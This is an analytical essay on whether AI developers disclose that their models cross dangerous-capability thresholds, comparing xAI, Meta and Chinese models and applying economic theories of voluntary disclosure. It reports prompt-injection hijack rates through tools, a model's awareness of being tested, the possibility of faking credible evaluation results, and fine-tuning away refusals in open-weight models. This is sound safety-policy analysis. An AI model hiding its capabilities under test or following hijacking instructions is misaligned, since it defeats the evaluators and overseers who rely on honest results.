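Grok 4's virology score was 60% or 71% in the earlier card, and xAI does not explain why it is now 55%. The new card's text also says Grok 4.20 scored below the human baseline on the cloning problems, although the table puts it seven points above. Despite these discrepancies, the model still appears to be at or above expert level on most of the biology tests. But the scores were not being compared with a threshold, so no declaration depended on their accuracy.

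xAI assessed Grok 4.20 by comparing it with other models rather than using a threshold. In chemistry and biology, it found the model broadly similar to Grok 4 and other frontier models, and judged that, with safeguards, it did not pose significantly more risk than earlier generations. On hacking, xAI reasoned that Grok 4.20 did not exceed the current frontier and so did not substantially increase the risk.

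This is an argument from marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of models already available. It has some force, because an attacker who can already use an equally good model gains little from a second one. But every developer near the frontier can point to the others in this way while all their models become more dangerous. The comparison with earlier Grok models also lets risk grow over time. xAI never measured Grok 4 against a capability level, so "no worse than before" has no fixed baseline. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High partly to avoid this problem.

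The comparison also covers safeguards, some of which had weakened. On AgentHarm, a test that gives a model with tools openly malicious tasks such as fraud, Grok 4 complied with 14% of the tasks and Grok 4.20 with 30%. Attempts to hijack the model with instructions hidden in its tools succeeded 2% of the time against Grok 4 and 33% against Grok 4.20. In ordinary conversation, Grok 4.20 still refused almost everything it should have.

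By September xAI was publishing more about biology. Its *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) presents tests of Grok 4.6 by LatchBio, a biology software company. LatchBio mixed routine biological tasks with 46 dangerous ones that looked like ordinary research. The hazard was hidden in data files or behind misleading labels. Grok 4.6 refused 59.2% of the dangerous tasks and completed 64.8% of the routine ones, and no other model exceeded 50% on both measures.

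That result is good relative to competitors, but Grok 4.6 still failed to refuse about two in five dangerous tasks. This does not breach the old limit of 1 in 20, which applied to a different set of queries. The gap shows how much an answer rate depends on whether the questions are disguised.

xAI writes in the same post that it tests biological capability before every release and confirms that the safeguards are adequate, and that Grok 4.6 is materially better at biological work than its predecessors. It reports no finding about a threshold. It does give a reason for keeping restrictions narrow: a model that refuses legitimate work can slow doctors and disease-monitoring programmes, and xAI considers this risk "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". A company that holds this view will see a real cost in any declaration that leads to broader refusals. It could still publish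 a capability finding and decide separately how much to block.

### Meta before April 2026

Meta published its first policy on dangerous AI capabilities, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. Two months later it released Llama 4 with open weights, so anyone could download the model's parameters. Once they had, Meta could not withdraw the model or enforce safeguards. In the model card, Meta described testing whether the models could help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, but it did not give the results. It did give a conclusion for cyberattacks, which was that Llama 4 introduced no risk that could plausibly enable a catastrophe.

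The policy made a declaration unlikely anyway, because a model had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario.

On 8 April 2026 Meta changed its policy, its flagship model and how it releases that model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* announced the new model, whose weights Meta did not release. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presented a stricter framework, in which a model needs only to "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, and promised a safety report for the company's most capable models. Meta's stated reason was that safety measures have to keep pace with the technology. Because these changes came together, it is impossible to say whether Llama 4 would have met the new definition or Muse Spark the old one.

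### Muse Spark's finding on weapons

Meta made its first declaration in its detailed safety report. Its 8 April post mentioned strong safeguards but left out the finding. In the version of the report dated 28 April, Meta variously writes that Muse Spark without safeguards was "likely" to reach the high-risk level for chemical and biological weapons, that it could not rule this out, and that the model "meets" the level.

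Those are different claims. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) later clarified which one Meta meant, at least for the newer model. When Meta describes a model as reaching the level, it means that it cannot rule this out before safeguards. By that usage, Meta's declaration for Muse Spark is precautionary, like those for Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

Meta's Muse Spark scored substantially above human experts on biological knowledge and on troubleshooting laboratory work. Meta also tested it on "bottlenecks", the practical steps where people trying to acquire, make or release a weapon tend to get stuck, and compared it with three open-weight models.

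| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

Model A did slightly better than Muse Spark on biological threats and equally well on operations, so anyone could already download a model with roughly the same abilities in these areas. This would have been a strong argument under Meta's earlier wording that Muse Spark did not uniquely enable anything. Meta made the finding anyway under its new wording, which is good evidence that the change of definition mattered. Meta does not name the three models, so their developers have not had to respond.

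Meta's framework requires the risk to be "moderate or lower" before a model is released. To reduce the risk to that level, Meta trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests, added mechanisms to detect and deter persistent misuse, and monitored users' behaviour over long periods. It did not describe all of these safeguards because it thought describing them all would weaken them.

### Hacking: from below the bar to not ruled out

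Meta judged in April that Muse Spark fell well short of its threshold for cyberattacks. The model solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 93% for Claude Opus 4.6. It solved none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, a harder test. Because Meta published these results, outsiders could see why it had not declared that the model crossed the threshold. They could not do this for Grok 4 at its launch.

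A judgement of this kind holds only if the model tried to do well on the tests. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta then found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities. On the dangerous-capability tests, Muse Spark almost never voiced suspicion of being tested. Meta admits that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its results look credible, and that behavioural tests alone cannot rule this out.

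Three months later, in July, Meta changed its cybersecurity finding, reporting that it could not rule out the high-risk level for Muse Spark 1.1. It kept the existing finding for chemical and biological weapons.

| Test | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 49.7% | 52.0% | 52.1% | 44.6% |
| DNA designs that evade screening | 54.1% | 63.2% | not given | not given |
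| Cybench | 65.4% | 92.9% | 100% | not given |
| CyberGym | 43.5% | 59.0% | 81.8% | not given |
| ExploitGym | not given | 0.8% | 14.8% | 1.4% |
| CyScenarioBench | 0.0% | 0.5% | 26.0% | not given |

Muse Spark 1.1 improved a great deal on Cybench but still did very poorly on the hardest tests. Meta could have argued that a model which almost never completes a CyScenarioBench task is no serious threat. Google had classified Gemini 3 Pro as below its critical level on a similar pattern of scores. Muse Spark 1.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly the same on ExploitGym, but Meta would not rule out that its model had reached its threshold, while Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached only the alert threshold.

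One test cannot show that the two models were equally capable. Meta's threshold is also easier to meet than Google's, since a "substantial contribution" to any one scenario is enough. Even so, in July 2026 Meta reported a possible crossing on evidence that it could have used to justify not reporting one, which would have been hard to predict a year earlier.

### Whether the finding is why the weights stayed closed

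The first-hand evidence does not establish that Meta found Muse Spark dangerous and kept its weights closed for that reason.

Meta's case for releasing Muse Spark depended on closed weights. A company can monitor users and block repeated misuse only while the model runs on computers it or its partners control. Meta also left out tests of malicious fine-tuning, in which someone retrains a downloaded model to remove its refusals, because it assumed users would not have the weights. These facts are equally consistent with Meta keeping the weights closed because of its safety assessment and with Meta deciding on a closed release first, perhaps for commercial reasons, and then designing its tests to match.

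Meta's later conduct makes the simple explanation harder to maintain. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a family of small open-weight models, and announced that it would also open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, as reported by Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. By September it had a newer model, Muse Spark 1.3, and would not say whether it would open that one, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Then on 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 under the name Muse Spark Open. (PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that they are the same model.)

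Meta found that two models in this family might be high-risk before safeguards. Three months after the second finding, it let anyone download a later model in the family. If Meta kept the weights closed in April because of the finding, something must have changed by October.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) does not state whether Muse Spark 1.2 was high-risk before safeguards. It reports that Meta gave the model additional safety training because of the risks of open weights, and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". Here Meta means that the model satisfied its conditions for release, whereas in the earlier reports a model that met the high-risk threshold was dangerous before safeguards. Meta refers readers to the model card for detailed results and promises a full evaluation report "soon".

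The full report will need to show how well the safety training survives fine-tuning. The model runs on two desktop computers, where Meta cannot monitor users, and both Meta and PyTorch offer tools for retraining it. If the model still refuses dangerous requests after retraining, Meta may have solved a problem that made open release hard to reconcile with its July finding. If users can easily remove the refusals, the risk after safeguards is close to the risk before them, and the distinction Meta's policy depends on disappears for this model.

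The closest Meta has come to an explanation concerns Muse Wonder, a different, stronger model that it has kept closed. In October Alexandr Wang, the head of Meta's AI work, said that the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg). Meta had given no performance data for Muse Wonder. "Security" might refer to dangerous capabilities or to the theft of trade secrets, and Wang did not link either to the April finding in that statement.

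Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued for openness on safety grounds. In *The Future is for Everyone*, he calls a balance of power the foundation of safety and objects to the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. In his August essay, he added that American open models should be the best in the world, so that Chinese ones do not take their place. On this view, withholding a model can also be dangerous. A declaration would identify a danger for Meta to weigh publicly against the benefits of openness, though it would not have to prevent a release. Kitson points out that Muse Wonder is in tension with Zuckerberg's argument, since he had recently suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

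### Chinese developers

The usual explanation for the main Chinese developers' silence is that they have not set a capability threshold to cross. None of them appeared on METR's December 2025 list of companies with safety policies, although Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, had promised at Seoul to write such a policy.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed a separate set of safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, an industry body with links to the Chinese government. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models, protect data and be more open about their safety work. The commitments did not define a level of dangerous capability or attach consequences to reaching one, so a company could keep all of them without ever having a threshold crossing to declare.

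When these developers publish safety results, they mostly measure how a model responds to harmful requests. DeepSeek did so in its peer-reviewed paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and higher with an external risk control system. Moonshot compared how its Kimi K2 and other open models handled harmful prompts, including some about chemical and biological weapons. These results, like xAI's answer rate, measure safeguards and don't show how much a model could help an attacker who got past its refusals.

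For an open-weight model this is the more important question, because anyone with the weights can try to train the refusals away. DeepSeek warned in the R1 paper that fine-tuning can undo a public model's protections, and that stronger reasoning makes dangerous plans more workable when a user gets around the safeguards. This comes close to the reasoning behind a capability threshold, but DeepSeek had no policy under which it could declare that a model had crossed one.

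Some Chinese institutions do use thresholds. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework in July 2025 with "red lines" that models must not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. It then tested a range of recent models and found that none had crossed a red line. It could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, though it thought firmer claims would need more detailed work. That result resembles Google's alerts, but it came from a laboratory assessing other organisations' models and did not oblige their developers to do anything.

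State-linked testing in China has otherwise added little to the public record, because most of the results are anonymous. Readers may learn that some models refused far fewer dangerous requests than others, but not which ones. The testers may privately give the names to the companies or the authorities, which could still lead to better safeguards. But customers and foreign governments cannot act on a private warning or tell which developers did well or badly.

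Moonshot released Kimi K3 with open weights in July 2026, after METR had compiled its list. Unless Moonshot had adopted a policy with capability levels by then, no test result for K3 could have led to a declaration like the one Meta made for Muse Spark 1.1 that month.

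## Whether the undeclared models were as capable

The argument's first premise is that the undeclared models had about the same dangerous abilities at release as the declared ones. To establish this, one tester would have to give both the same test with their safeguards off. Otherwise refusals would distort the results, because they can change sharply for reasons unrelated to ability. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a study of Chinese AI for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, reports that Tencent's models went from refusing 98% of a set of harmful biology questions to refusing 6% within a few releases.

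A similar rank on general benchmarks isn't enough to show that an undeclared model was as capable as a declared one. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suspects that developers trailing the leaders tune their models more heavily for popular benchmarks. Even tests of dangerous knowledge can mislead. In Meta's testing, Llama 4 Maverick scored 85.9% on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, less than three points below Muse Spark, which came out a year later. But on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1% and Muse Spark 49.7%.

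General ability is still some evidence of dangerous capability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) found a strong correlation between models' general reasoning and their success at hacking exercises. But that correlation is across many models, and two models with similar general reasoning could still differ considerably in hacking ability.

### Tests by outside organisations

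The broadest comparison is Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which tested 18 models from seven developers, finishing on 10 July 2025. The laboratory based its method on a framework it wrote with the consultancy Concordia AI. It sorted the models into green, yellow and red zones, where a model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. It found that most of these recent models might have crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry, but that none had for cyberattacks. Only five of the 18 were closed models, so that majority must include several that anyone could download.

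This only weakly supports the premise, because the zones are wide enough to hold models of quite different ability, and the laboratory did not test Claude Opus 4, then the only model with a declaration. The update by Liu and colleagues in February 2026 covered 13 newer models, including Grok 4, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and several Chinese models, but added no new biology or chemistry tests. In its hacking tests, models solved easy and medium exercises quickly but consistently failed those that needed long planning, and they rarely recovered when a first attempt went wrong.

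The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US national standards agency, tests AI models for the government. In November 2025 it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the leading American ones. CAISI had also evaluated DeepSeek's models that September. Remler emphasises its finding that agents built on those models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. That test measures how easily an outsider can hijack a model, which has little bearing on how much the model could help its own user carry out an attack.

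CAISI and UK AISI came closest to a fair comparison in the summer of 2026, when they tested Kimi K3 on hacking. CAISI ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled so that refusals would not hide their abilities. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), scored 24%. The tasks used 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest comparison models achieved the ability to run arbitrary code on 20 of the 41, on average, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did so on none.

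Despite that large gap, Kimi K3 completed an attack on a simulated company network, though the network had no defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes UK AISI's conclusion that the model could attack small, weakly defended businesses by itself once someone had directed it and given it a way into the network. The security company Irregular reached a similar view in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions, although the model's research into software flaws did not lead to an attack with a confirmed effect.

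These results suggest that Kimi K3 was not comparable to the leading American models at hacking, but it might still have met a lower standard. The month Moonshot released Kimi K3, Meta declared that it could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 had crossed its cyber threshold. That model had produced working attacks on 5 of 869 tasks in a related test. ExploitBench and Meta's test use different tasks, so we cannot tell from these scores which model was more dangerous.

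Remler's own assessment, from June 2026, covers seven Chinese developers: Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. It assesses hacking using published scores from the Cybench exercises. Remler judges that DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking could do routine security testing but needed human help with complicated attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 could do some of the work of a mid-level professional unaided. He argues that policymakers should care more about what Chinese models can do than about how far they trail. I think that is right for judging danger, but the complaint about unfair competition also depends on the gap.

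### Muse Spark and Kimi K2.5

Muse Spark and Kimi K2.5 are the best pair for a detailed comparison. Meta made a declaration about Muse Spark's chemical and biological weapons capability in April 2026, while Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 with open weights earlier that year without a declaration. Meta ran both models through the same tests. It discarded refusals before scoring, and for some tests it used a version of Muse Spark with little safety training.

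| Test (scores out of 100) | Muse Spark | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting in molecular biology | 54.4 | 45.1 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 49.7 | 41.6 |
| Practical knowledge of human pathogens | 55.7 | 53.8 |
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 88.4 | 86.8 |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 85.6 | 82.0 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 87.3 | 79.5 |
| Analysing DNA sequences with software | 97.3 | 94.2 |
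| Biological design: improving protein binding | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Biological design: predicting immune binding | 68.2 | 71.5 |
| Biological design: spotting harmful mutations | 62.0 | 40.8 |
| Biological design: finding new proteins | 36.7 | 23.3 |
| Biological design: finding a virus's binding protein | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Deceiving a person over a long conversation | 57.3 | 54.0 |

Muse Spark was ahead on 11 of the 13 measures, but the median gap was only 3.6 points. On the virology test, the two models were eight points apart, and both scored around twice the human experts' average. Muse Spark beat Llama 4 by almost 24 points on the same test.

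Some of these gaps are small enough to be noise. When Meta tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in April and again in July, its virology score fell from 46.9% to 44.6%, and its score for writing laboratory robot instructions rose from 93.1 to 99.2. The pathogen test has only 100 questions, so Muse Spark's lead there is about two questions. The molecular biology, virology and protocol gaps are larger, and all three favour Muse Spark, so it was probably somewhat better at practical laboratory problems.

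This comparison supports a limited version of the premise that the undeclared models were as capable. On these tests, Kimi K2.5 was slightly weaker than Meta's model, for which Meta could not rule out a dangerous level of ability. If Moonshot had adopted Meta's policy and seen these scores, it would have had trouble ruling that level out too. Meta concluded from this group of tests that "a variety of frontier models" had the core abilities needed for work with harmful biological agents.

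But Meta also based its declaration on its 44 "bottleneck" tasks, for which it did not publish a score for Kimi K2.5 by name. Meta classed an answer as at least "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the available marks. By that measure, Muse Spark was roughly matched by one unnamed open-weight model, which Meta describes as near the best of the open-weight models then available. This model may or may not be Kimi K2.5.

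The bottleneck results have their own weakness, because Meta used that same open-weight model to grade every answer, including its own. A model may give higher scores to answers that resemble what it would have written. Experts wrote the marking scheme, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it. The experts also disagreed about which mistakes would be fatal to an attack, so Meta left such mistakes out of the scores.

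Anthropic, the first company to make a declaration, is missing from the most detailed comparison, which is Meta's comparison of biology capabilities. Meta wanted to include Claude Opus 4.6 but could not, because the model's safeguards led it to refuse too many questions.

### xAI and the earlier Meta models

Meta did not report biology scores for any xAI model. xAI's own virology scores for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, both around 55%, are slightly higher than any score in Meta's tables, but xAI may have used different questions and prompts. On hacking, Remler's chart of Cybench results shows Grok 4 setting a new high among American models in mid-2025, shortly before GPT-5 overtook it. xAI also reported that score itself, using its own software to run the test. This evidence suggests that xAI's undeclared models were comparable, but almost all of it comes from xAI.

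Meta's silence about Llama 4 looks justified. The model scored only four points above the experts' average in virology and zero on three of the five biological design tasks. Meta released it in April 2025, before any developer had made a declaration. These tests were run a year later and can't prove that Llama 4 was below every threshold, but they give no reason to think Meta was hiding a dangerous model.

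### Objections to the comparison

Most of these scores come from questions and computer tasks, which are weaker evidence of real uplift than trials with people. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) described one such trial, in which people without a scientific background tried to write instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible plan were 4.7 times as high for those with a leading model as for those with only the internet (2.8 to 7.9, presumably a 95% range). UK AISI did not name the models, so the result doesn't show whether declared and undeclared models helped equally.

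Remler notes that the most rigorous studies of AI and biological weapons leave out Chinese models. In February 2026, for example, researchers tested only models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as agents on biological tasks. This gap matters more than a difference of a few points on a virology test, because Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 depended partly on a trial with human participants, and there is no equivalent result for Kimi K2.5.

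Another objection is that testers don't draw out every model's abilities equally well. The Cybench scores in Remler's chart come from several organisations that gave models different tools and different numbers of attempts. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model and raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. A gap of that size between two models could therefore come from how they were tested.

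Meta's results have the same problem. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a version of Muse Spark that has several copies of the model work on a problem together. This raised its score on human pathogens by 5.2 points, more than Muse Spark's lead over Kimi K2.5, and its score on laboratory protocols by 6.4 points. Its molecular biology score fell slightly. Someone who downloads Kimi K2.5 could build a similar arrangement. Meta presumably also knows better how to get good answers from its own model than from a competitor's, which would make Kimi K2.5 look weaker than it is.

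There may be an error in the other direction, with question tests making the Chinese models look closer to the American ones than they are. Remler reports that Chinese developers train models on the answers of stronger American models, a practice known as distillation. This may transfer answers to familiar kinds of question better than it transfers the skill of carrying out a long task. The hacking results fit this pattern, but they don't establish that distillation is the cause.

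### How many months behind

The last objection concerns which model the undeclared one should be compared with. Thresholds stay fixed while the leading models improve, so a model that trails the leaders at its release can still be as capable as the model on which another developer first reported crossing a threshold, and it would then have crossed that threshold too.

Whether this has happened depends on how long it takes open-weight models to catch up. Four estimates are available.

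| What was compared | Match | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks, late 2025 | Best open models with earlier closed ones | About 4 months |
| Length of task a model can complete, late 2025 | Best open models with earlier closed ones | Up to 8 months |
| General ability, CAISI's tests | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| Hacking, CAISI's tests | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 4 months |

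UK AISI made the late 2025 estimates using data published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and by METR. The others are based on the release dates of the models that CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found similar to that model. The estimates suggest that the best open-weight models lag by about four to eight months. Most Chinese models will be further behind, because each estimate uses the strongest one available.

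Anthropic made its declaration for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If biology follows the general pattern, open-weight models would have caught up with Opus 4 between September 2025 and January 2026, about when Kimi K2.5 appeared. Fourteen months after the declaration, Moonshot released Kimi K3. I would be surprised if Kimi K3 were still weaker in biology than Opus 4, but I can't confirm from a shared test that it has caught up.

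For hacking, the same calculation starts from February 2026, when OpenAI first rated a model High, and gives a date between June and October. CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 falls at the early end of that range if Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's model were about equally good at hacking. The lag is probably longer for the hardest skills. No open-weight model in the ExploitBench comparison had gained full control on any of the 41 tasks, so the lag could not be calculated. The Decoder describes CAISI tests going back to early 2025 in which US and Chinese models both improved at hacking, but the Chinese models still trailed.

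The premise that the undeclared models were as capable therefore holds better when they are compared with a fixed threshold than with the current leaders. At release, the main Chinese models were usually some months behind the best American ones. This lag weakens the complaint that a Chinese developer was selling an equally capable product without the burden, at least to customers who wanted the most capable model. It doesn't excuse a developer for not declaring later, once a model has probably reached the level at which Anthropic or OpenAI felt obliged to act.

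### Why open weights add to the risk

Two models with equal ability can pose very different risks if one of them is open-weight. Meta measured refusals on BioTIER, a set of 501 prompts about dangerous biology. Its Meta AI product, which runs on Muse Spark, refused 98.0% of them, while the open-weight Kimi K2.5 refused 21.2%. On the virology questions that biosecurity experts thought a model should refuse, Meta AI refused 86.7% and Kimi K2.5 refused none. But Kimi K2.5 refused 86.6% of the prompts in Meta's own chemical weapons test.

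Better refusals would help less than these figures suggest, because users can cheaply train them out of a downloaded model and switch off any classifier. Closed models have weaknesses too, and UK AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested. But safeguards can become much harder to bypass. An expert needed 10 minutes for one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The developer of a closed model can also fix the weakness afterwards and ban the user. The developer of an open-weight model can do neither for copies that people already have, and those copies may become more capable as others build better tools around them.

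A late declaration can achieve less for an open-weight model than for a closed one. If a developer tests an open-weight model a few months after release and finds that it had reached a threshold all along, the finding might influence the next model, but the developer could not recall the weights already released. With a closed model, the developer could add safeguards that day.

How much an open-weight model helps attackers also depends on how many similar models are already available. The first at a given capability level gives them something they could not get before, while the tenth adds much less. Meta's bottleneck tests suggest that by April 2026 at least one downloadable model was already close to Muse Spark. Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used them to fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. This benefit is easier to see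 in cybersecurity than in biology, because a defender can use a model to find and repair a software flaw quickly, while a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute.

"Adaptation buffer" is UK AISI's term for the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. Safeguards on the leading closed models can preserve that time for defenders, but only until someone releases an equally capable model without effective safeguards. If developers who release their weights trail Anthropic and OpenAI by four to eight months, a declaration by either company can keep an ability from spreading for roughly that long.

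## What a developer's silence tells an observer

The third premise of the argument is that a developer loses little or nothing by staying silent. Whether this is true depends on what customers, investors and governments conclude when a developer publishes no findings about dangerous capabilities. Economists have studied this kind of question since around 1980, mostly for sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. They first concluded that silence should hurt a seller badly, and much of the later work explains why it often doesn't.

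### Unravelling

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may say nothing or give only a minimum. A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have earned more by promising at least seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty if the seller says nothing.

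The same reasoning applies to dangerous AI. Suppose a model's danger runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and every developer has measured its own model. Each developer suffers a penalty equal to the danger that observers believe its model poses. The penalty stands for lost customers, closer regulation or a worse reputation.

1. If nobody publishes, observers assume average danger, 0.5. Every developer below 0.5 then gains by publishing its result.
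2. Once those developers have published, the silent ones average 0.75, so developers between 0.5 and 0.75 gain by publishing too.
3. The average among the silent rises to 0.875, and the process continues until only a developer at the very top of the scale has no reason to publish.

Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who chooses which facts to show a customer. The customer's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", assuming that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information. The salesman then does best by disclosing everything. If the customer can absorb only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the customer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. Readers of a long system card could likewise assume that any missing test result would be no better than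 the weakest one reported.

On this reasoning, an observer should treat a developer that publishes nothing about biological weapons as if it had said it could not rule out that its model had crossed the threshold. Under strict unravelling, the observer would go further and assume the model was at the top of the scale. Silence would then damage a developer's reputation at least as much as a precautionary declaration, and the third premise would be false.

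The result needs strong assumptions: the seller knows the product's quality, buyers know that the seller knows, and anyone can check the seller's statements at no cost. Milgrom acknowledges that under these assumptions the buyer can in effect verify even the sentence "I have reported everything I know."

Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which is easy to check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is hard to check because "best" is too vague. A score on a published virology test is more like the diamond's weight. A finding that a model does not "significantly help" a novice is closer to the doctor's claim, so a developer with a safe model may struggle to prove that it is safe.

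### When observers don't know who has tested

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not hurt the business's future earnings. One answer is that investors cannot tell whether a manager has any information to release, so a manager with bad news can hide among those with no news. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* sets out this answer mathematically.

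Suppose that only half of the developers have tested their models, and that the others cannot prove that they haven't. Developers that have tested publish their results if their model's danger is below some cut-off, *t*, and stay silent if it is above. Observers' beliefs about the silent developers determine the cut-off.

1. Untested developers are 0.5 of all developers, and their average danger is 0.5.
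2. Tested developers above the cut-off are 0.5(1 − *t*) of all developers, and their average danger is (1 + *t*)/2.
3. The average danger of everyone who is silent is therefore [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5(1 − *t*) × (1 + *t*)/2] ÷ [0.5 + 0.5(1 − *t*)], which simplifies to (2 − *t*²)/(4 − 2*t*).
4. A tested developer exactly at the cut-off must do equally well either way. Publishing brings a penalty of *t*, and silence brings the average from step 3, so *t* = (2 − *t*²)/(4 − 2*t*).
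5. Multiplying out gives *t*² − 4*t* + 2 = 0. The solutions are 2 + √2 and 2 − √2, and only the second, about 0.59, lies between 0 and 1.

Unravelling starts but stops with about 41% of the tested developers still silent. Observers assume a danger of 0.59 for every silent developer, tested or not. The silent developers that have tested actually average 0.79, while the untested ones average 0.5 and so lower the observers' estimate. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) describes firms that hide bad results as riding on the coattails of firms that have no results.

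As the share of developers that have tested rises, a silent developer is less likely to be mistaken for one that has not tested. If *q* is that share, the same steps give a cut-off of (1 − √(1 − *q*))/*q*.

| Share of developers that have tested | Cut-off, and danger that observers assume from silence | Share of tested developers that stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.51 | 49% |
| 50% | 0.59 | 41% |
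| 90% | 0.76 | 24% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 9% |
| 100% | 1.00 | None |

Even when nine in ten developers have tested, about a quarter of those can hide their results. How harshly an observer should judge silence therefore depends on whether the developer could plausibly have no results. Smith doubts that companies giving no earnings forecast lack the information to make one, since a firm can hardly know nothing useful about its own earnings. It is similarly hard to believe that a large AI developer has no results from quick biology tests, several of which are standard across the industry. The developer could more plausibly lack results from a trial with human participants, which takes far more time and money.

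When Grok 4 launched, xAI's adviser Dan Hendrycks said that the company had run tests, so a lack of testing could not explain its silence about the results. xAI published high virology scores the following month, which suggests that an observer who had assumed the worst would have been right to worry. This is only one case, though, and the theory does not explain why xAI then published such scores.

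### When proof is expensive

Developers can also stay silent when all of them have tested, if publishing has a cost. Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, showed this in 1983. In the simple version that Smith presents, a firm publishes only if the resulting improvement in investors' beliefs is worth more than the cost of publishing.

Suppose again that all developers have tested, and that a developer loses an amount *c*, on the same scale as the penalty, by proving its result to outsiders. A developer at the cut-off *t* loses *t* + *c* if it publishes and (1 + *t*)/2 if it does not. These are equal when *t* = 1 − 2*c*. If *c* is 0.1, the most dangerous fifth of developers stay silent, and observers assume a danger of 0.9 for them. If *c* is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

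A small cost of publishing therefore keeps few developers silent, and silence remains very bad news. Only a large cost makes silence uninformative. In Dye's case, by contrast, a dangerous developer can hide among untested ones even when publishing costs nothing.

For AI developers, disclosure has drawbacks beyond the expense of a report. A convincing biology result may need a laboratory trial, and publishing the details could help an attacker, which is why Google withheld its attack scenarios. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) describes a later result of Verrecchia's, that firms disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. Most tests of dangerous capability are imprecise, which should make silence more common.

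### How people read silence in experiments

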